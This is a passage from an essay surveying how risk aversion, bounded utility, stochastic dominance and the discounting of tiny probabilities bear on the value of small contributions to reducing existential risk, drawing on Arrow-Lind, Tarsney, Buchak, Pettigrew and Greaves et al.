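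So the employee's effect depends on what they would do after leaving as well as on who would replace them. Bengio has an interest in recruiting for LawZero, just as Anthropic has an interest in keeping its staff, but Carlsmith also makes the comparison Bengio asks for. Carlsmith writes that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because he has changed his mind about the ethics of working there.

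## Risk aversion, tiny probabilities and a very uncertain world

Someone who gives money or takes a job to prevent an existential catastrophe will almost certainly make no difference to whether one happens. The expected value comes from a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Many people dislike gambles like that and would rather do a smaller amount of good reliably. Whether they should still value a small contribution in proportion to its effect on risk depends on what they are averse to.

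### Spreading a small risk over many people

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued for ignoring risk aversion when the public bears the risk. They concluded that a government "should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*), because it can divide the gains and losses among so many people that each person's share is trivial.

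Suppose a project is equally likely to gain $30 million or lose $10 million, for an expected gain of $10 million. Taxpayers who each earn $40,000 and have logarithmic utility split the result equally. If 10,000 people share it, each gains $3,000 or loses $1,000, and would give up about $50 of the average gain to avoid the risk, or about $500,000 in total. If 10 million people share it, each gains $3 or loses $1, and together they would give up only about $500.

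A short proof by Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, makes it clear what the argument assumes. Let Z be the project's total return, X a person's income without it, and u′(X) the value to that person of one more dollar. If n people share the project and n is large, each person's expected gain in utility is about E[Z × u′(X)]/n, where

E[Z × u′(X)] = E[Z] × E[u′(X)] + Cov(Z, u′(X))

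The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the project tends to pay when people are poor and negative if it tends to pay when they are rich. If the return is independent of income, the covariance is zero and only the expected return matters. Otherwise, sharing the project among more people doesn't make the covariance negligible relative to the expected return, because both shrink at the same rate.

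Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that cuts everyone's income from $40,000 to $10,000. A project that pays each person $10 in the disaster and nothing otherwise has an expected return of $1, but people with logarithmic utility would value it as much as a certain $3.08. A project that pays $1.11 in normal times and nothing in the disaster has the same expected return and is worth only $0.77. (The same effect raised the value of preventing one catastrophe in Martin and Pindyck's model when others threatened.)

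Taxes can create a correlation even if the project is unrelated to the economy. If the government passes on the returns by changing the rate of income tax, each person's share depends on their income. Foldes and Rees conclude that the theorem applies in very few circumstances.

A more basic problem for existential risk is that the theorem requires each person's share to shrink as the population grows. Foldes and Rees point out that this requirement fails for public goods, which people don't divide up. Survival is a public good, because lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million lowers it by that much for everyone, however many people there are.

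### Curved utility, straight probabilities

Arrow and Lind's argument isn't needed to justify linear accounting for small changes in the *probability* of catastrophe. Suppose the future has value V if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, and let u be a utility function that may be as curved as we like. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by d raises expected utility by

d × [u(V) − u(0)]

The gain in expected utility from reducing existential risk is exactly proportional to the size of the reduction in probability. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility therefore values two equal reductions twice as much as one. Risk aversion changes only how much other good they would give up for each reduction.

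Some philosophers and economists put an upper limit on utility to avoid fanaticism, the view that one should give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a good enough outcome. But in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that a limit can make people more willing to give up a benefit for a small reduction in extinction risk, because an extra benefit adds almost nothing to a future that is already near the limit.

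For example, let the utility of x future lives be 1 − e^(−x/10¹²), which never exceeds 1. Suppose that survival means 10¹³ future lives, that extinction means almost none, and that the risk of extinction is 1%. Someone who counted lives would prefer reducing that risk to saving one life if the reduction were more than 1 in 10¹³. With bounded utility, nearly all the expected utility of saving a life comes from the case where humanity dies out, so it is about 0.01 × 10⁻¹², and a reduction of about 1 in 10¹⁴ is enough to match it. Bounding utility therefore makes the required reduction ten times smaller. If the starting risk were 50%, it would make the required reduction five times larger.

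### Better at every level

People who reject expected utility need a different argument, and the most ambitious one uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely.

Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2, so it stochastically dominates the heads ticket, even though it pays nothing if the coin lands heads. Almost all theories of rational choice, including those that allow strong risk aversion, forbid choosing a stochastically dominated option.

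Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) combines this principle with background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how good the world is apart from one's own action. Suppose someone can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives but also more likely to cause a death.

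Now suppose the person cares about the total value of the world but doesn't know precisely what it is. For any level x, a successful gamble brings the world up to x if the background would have fallen short by at most two lives. A failed gamble takes the world below x if the background would have exceeded x by less than one life. Success and failure are equally likely, but the interval in which success helps is twice as wide as the one in which failure hurts. So the gamble raises the chance of reaching x unless the probability density changes steeply over those three lives. If this is true for every x, the gamble dominates, and even a very risk-averse person should take it.

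In the paper's main example, the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its average. The density then changes by less than 2% over three lives, so the gamble easily dominates.

The table shows how good a gamble has to be in order to dominate. Each gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death, and some chance of saving either two lives or 2,000. The ±500 figures are Tarsney's, and the wider ranges use the same formula:

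| 95% range of the background | Chance needed of saving 2 lives | Chance needed of saving 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| ±500 lives | 25.23% | 0.30% |
| ±5,000 lives | 25.02% | 0.043% |
| ±50,000 lives | 25.002% | 0.027% |
| Needed for higher expected value | 25% | 0.025% |

With the narrowest background, dominance requires taking the modest gamble at almost the same chance of success as expected value does. But it permits refusing the 2,000-life gamble until the chance of success is twelve times what expected value requires. This gap nearly disappears as the background gets wider.

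### How wide and how heavy-tailed

The paper proves a general condition. For each amount of good, take the difference between two options' chances of achieving at least that much. Let G be the total area where the difference favours the first option, and L the total area where it favours the other. The first option dominates if

G/L > the largest ratio between background densities at any two points within the range of possible payoffs

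In the first gamble, G is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and L is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the density may change by up to a factor of two over a range of three lives. The density of a Laplace distribution with scale ρ changes by at most a factor of e^(w/ρ) over a range w. If ρ is large compared with the stakes, this factor is close to 1, and any option with a clearly higher expected value dominates.

Dominance requires tails that are exponential or heavier. With a normal distribution, the density falls by a larger factor per life the further out we go, so the gamble eventually lowers the chance of ending up at or above some very bad level. With the same ±500 range, this happens about 120 standard deviations below the average, where the background has less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ chance of falling. Dominance then strictly fails, but it would be odd to refuse the gamble for that reason.

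Tarsney argues that the probability distribution for the total value of the world has heavy tails, because that value depends on how many beings exist anywhere, and physicists know of no upper limit on the size of the universe. Giving even a little credence to a heavy-tailed distribution also makes the overall distribution heavy-tailed, because the heavy-tailed part accounts for most of the probability far from the average.

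One weakness of the argument is that it requires the background to be independent of the action's effects. If someone is unsure how much a happy life is worth, that uncertainty affects the value of both lives on other planets and lives saved here, so it doesn't count as background. The argument also doesn't apply to people who care only about the effects of their own actions, since how well the rest of the universe is doing is irrelevant to them.

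The argument fails for very small probabilities. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and the other offers a probability p of an astronomically large benefit. *Exceeding Expectations* finds that the gamble can't dominate unless p is at least roughly 1/w, where w is the width, in lives, of the middle half of the background distribution. Tarsney thinks w is at least a billion, so the threshold is about one in a billion or lower. Making the prize larger barely helps. If p is 10⁻³⁰, people are still free to prefer the certain benefit even when the prize is 10⁵² lives.

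Greaves and MacAskill estimate that asteroid tracking achieves a reduction of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100, which is far below one in a billion. For that gift to dominate saving a life, the range would have to be about 2 × 10¹⁵ lives wide. The observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies, so this is about 10,000 lives per galaxy. That much uncertainty isn't extravagant for someone who thinks life elsewhere is quite likely, but someone who is nearly certain that we are alone would have much less reason to accept a range that wide.

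### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative to expected utility, which lets people give more weight to worse outcomes. Pettigrew (2022) explains it in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one nature reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the certain 49 hardly seems irrational.

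In Buchak's theory, Sheila has a risk function R, which turns each probability into a weight. For three outcomes ranked from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the risk-weighted value is

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

She starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, she is risk-averse. With k = 1.5, the gamble is worth about 35 species to her.

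For a small change in risk, this theory gives another slope. If extinction has value 0 and survival has value V, a small increase d in the chance of survival q is worth about R′(q) × d × V. With k = 1.5, R′(q) takes these values:

| Chance of survival | Value of a small increase, compared with expected value |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.49 times as much |
| 90% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 1.06 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.15 |

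A risk-averse person who thinks survival is likely should therefore value a small reduction in extinction risk about 50% more than a risk-neutral person does. This result seems to favour work on existential risk, but it assumes that extinction is the worst possible outcome.

### Futures worse than extinction

Pettigrew drops that assumption. In his model, one unit of value is a year of life at an extraordinary level of happiness. The last column shows the weight of each future when k is 1.5:

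| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chance of every other future in proportion. This adds about a billion units of expected value. But the risk-averse weights make the miserable future count almost five times as much as the happy one, so a donor with k = 1.5 should prefer not to donate, and should even prefer an equal increase in the chance of extinction. With these numbers, a donor should stop favoring the donation when k reaches about 1.4.

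Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He thinks many readers will see the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it, such as adding up everyone's pleasure and pain, but he remains agnostic. The result is also sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were ten times lower, the same risk-averse donor would favour preventing extinction.

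Pettigrew also argues that even people who aren't risk-averse may have to choose as if they were, because their choice affects others. For example, the leader of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch might be unable to consult them but know that three would rather turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak is stricter about decisions for another person, holding that we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know that person's own. Pettigrew finds this too strong if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the person is that cautious.

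Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains the climbing example: people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if the recipient might be cautious. They add that our choices affect which people will exist and how those people feel about risk. Suppose a child born to you now would be cautious and have an uncertain life, while a child born later would be bold and have a certain but only satisfactory one. If you judge by the risk attitude of the child you will have, either choice can turn out to be wrong.

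Their most practical objection is that people who fear a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to replace some chance of misery with an equal chance of a happy or mediocre future than with an equal chance of extinction. Attempts to cause extinction could also make misery more likely, for example through war. These replies give a risk-averse person good reasons not to hasten extinction, but they don't show that every reduction in extinction risk is worthwhile, because the chance of a terrible future still counts against a project that saves humanity without improving its prospects.

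The dominance argument can settle more than this, because Buchak's theory also forbids dominated choices. In Pettigrew's model, G/L is about 100 for the donation compared with doing nothing, and the possible payoffs span 2 × 10¹⁹ units. If the background is independent and has a Laplace distribution, the donation dominates once ρ reaches about 4.3 × 10¹⁸, a 95% range of roughly ±1.3 × 10¹⁹. Someone who is as unsure about the value of everything else as about that of humanity's future should therefore donate, even with k = 1.5. Pettigrew's result holds only if most of the uncertainty is about humanity's future.

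### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Tarsney traces this idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, and names Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders. The idea gives a simple answer to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in return for some money. If the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is small enough, we can ignore it.

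A simple probability cut-off doesn't work, because we can divide almost any event into parts that each fall below it. In a lottery with a billion tickets, every ticket has a negligible chance of winning, but one of them will win. People who want to ignore tiny probabilities can instead use tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, such as the top and bottom 0.01% by probability.

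A small contribution to reducing existential risk usually makes a small difference to a probability that isn't small. If the chance of extinction is 50%, someone who ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes still counts extinction, and values a reduction to 49.9999% almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser does. If the chance is 0.001%, they give no weight even to eliminating it. So whether tail discounting dismisses a contribution depends on the starting risk, not on the size of the contribution.

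Ignoring small contributions at every level of risk requires ignoring small differences in probability, which Tarsney proves leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone ignores differences of up to 1 in 1,000, and imagine 1,000 equally likely situations, each with a value of 1,001. A trade adds 1 to the value of every situation but takes 1,001 from one of them. The person accepts because the loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. After 1,000 such trades, each taking from a different situation, every situation has a value of 1,000, so the person is certain to be worse off.

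*Against Anti-Fanaticism* allows people to avoid this by having no fixed preference between small certain gains and small changes in risk. They can accept many of the trades, as long as they remember their past choices and refuse the last trade. This saves one person from a certain loss, but doesn't help if a thousand people each make one trade and nobody keeps count.

Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) shows that every theory has at least one of three unattractive features. Some theories require giving up any guaranteed payoff for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. Others permit turning down the chance of a gain, however large, to avoid a very slightly higher risk. The rest allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

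### A billion people who each ignore one in a billion

Suppose an asteroid will destroy the Earth unless someone stops it. Each of a billion people can launch an interceptor with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of stopping the asteroid. If everyone ignores chances that small, nobody launches, and all 8 billion people die. If everyone launches, the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. Parfit's engineers made the same kind of mistake when they ignored one-in-a-million faults in their reactors.

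In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen uses a collective problem of this kind to argue that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the far future. Even if one person's chance of preventing extinction is negligible, a group's chance may not be. According to a forum summary of the paper, she thinks $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly lower extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000. A $100 donor's proportional share of that reduction is one in a trillion. If ten million such donors each ignored their share, they would together give up a reduction that would save 80,000 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

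One reply is to keep discounting small probabilities but to apply the discount to whole policies instead of single acts. This has the advantage of distinguishing many small independent chances from one small chance that everyone shares. If all the interceptors have the same design, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the design works at all, launching a billion of them is still almost certain to fail. Pascal's mugging may be similar, because a billion people paying the same mugger doesn't make the mugger's story more likely to be true.

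But judging each person by what the whole group could achieve leads to bad decisions when the group doesn't act together. If a thousand interceptors have already made success certain, launching another is a waste, as was adding a fifth rescuer to Parfit's platform. It is better to use the group only to decide whether a chance is too small to count, and then value each act by its marginal effect. Even then, somebody has to choose the group. A $100 gift is part of this year's donations to one charity, all spending on AI safety, and everything people will ever do to prevent extinction. The gift may count if we use the largest group but not if we use the smallest, and nothing about the gift itself determines which group is the right one.

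A related proposal is to judge a series of one's own decisions together. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would then want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Sheila's case supports this. With k = 1.5, she prefers the certain 49 species on a single trip. But if she judged about 300 independent trips together, she would prefer to gamble on all of them, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out.

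Luck evens out over repeated gambles much less reliably when the probabilities are tiny. Someone who faces a thousand independent one-in-a-billion chances in a lifetime has only a one-in-a-million chance that any of them succeeds. That is far too few gambles for one person's luck to even out, although everyone's decisions combined may be enough. Extinction also ends the series, so later successes can't make up for it.

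Discounters could also accept the collective loss and say that rationality concerns only what one person can achieve. That is consistent, but in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) warns that it is hard to reject work on existential risk this way without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He thinks it equally naive to insist on prioritising extinction when the chance of preventing it is one in a quadrillion. His comparison gives good support to contributions that resemble votes, where many people each add a little to a substantial total, but much less to a long shot that would stay negligible even if a billion people tried it.

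### The world, or one's own difference

Some people are averse to a different risk, that their own effort will be wasted. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that once people are averse to risk, wanting to make a difference and wanting the world to be better can lead to different choices, and that aversion to risk about the difference one makes can then work against benevolence.

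Suppose there is a 50% chance of an epidemic that will kill 1,000 people, and nine other people will certainly die of malaria unless a donor helps them. The donor can save those nine, or can pay for a treatment that saves 20 people if the epidemic comes and nobody if it doesn't:

| | Deaths if the epidemic comes | Deaths if it doesn't | Lives the donor saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1,000 | 0 | 9 for certain |
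| Epidemic treatment | 989 | 9 | 20 or 0 |

Suppose the donor uses Buchak's theory with k = 1.5. If they apply it only to the lives they personally save, the treatment looks like a gamble and is worth about seven lives, so the malaria option is better. If they apply it to the total number of deaths, the treatment is better, because it helps in the worse case and so resembles insurance for the world.

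Being risk-averse about the difference they make can even lead people to choose dominated options. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dam is about to fail and kill 100 people. An adjustment would save the dam if it was about to fail, but would make a sound dam fail and kill 99. The adjustment therefore replaces a 50% chance of 100 deaths with a 50% chance of 99, so anyone who cares only about how many people die should prefer it. But someone who is risk-averse about their own effect sees an even chance of saving 100 people or killing 99, and may well refuse even if they have no special objection to causing deaths.

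Risk aversion raises the same collective problem. Suppose 1,000 donors can each save nine people for certain, or take an independent 50% chance of saving 20. If they all choose the certain option to be sure of making a difference, they save 9,000 people. If they all gamble, they save 10,000 on average, with less than a 0.1% chance of saving fewer than 9,000. So if each donor avoids the risk of saving no one, more people will almost certainly die.

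Greaves and her colleagues allow that wanting to make a difference may sometimes be compatible with benevolence, and that it may be a good source of motivation. But Tarsney makes a similar point to theirs about small contributions, arguing that what ultimately matters is how well things turn out. From that point of view, an action against extinction slightly changes a substantial probability.

The value of such contributions depends greatly on whether a donor is averse to risk about the world or about the difference they make. Take an action that lowers extinction risk from 1% to 0.9999%, and suppose that nothing is worse than extinction. A donor with k = 1.5 who is averse to risk about the world values the action at 1.49 times its expected value. If the same donor is instead averse to risk about the difference they make, they give the one-in-a-million chance of success a weight of one in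 a billion, and so value the action at a thousandth of its expected value.
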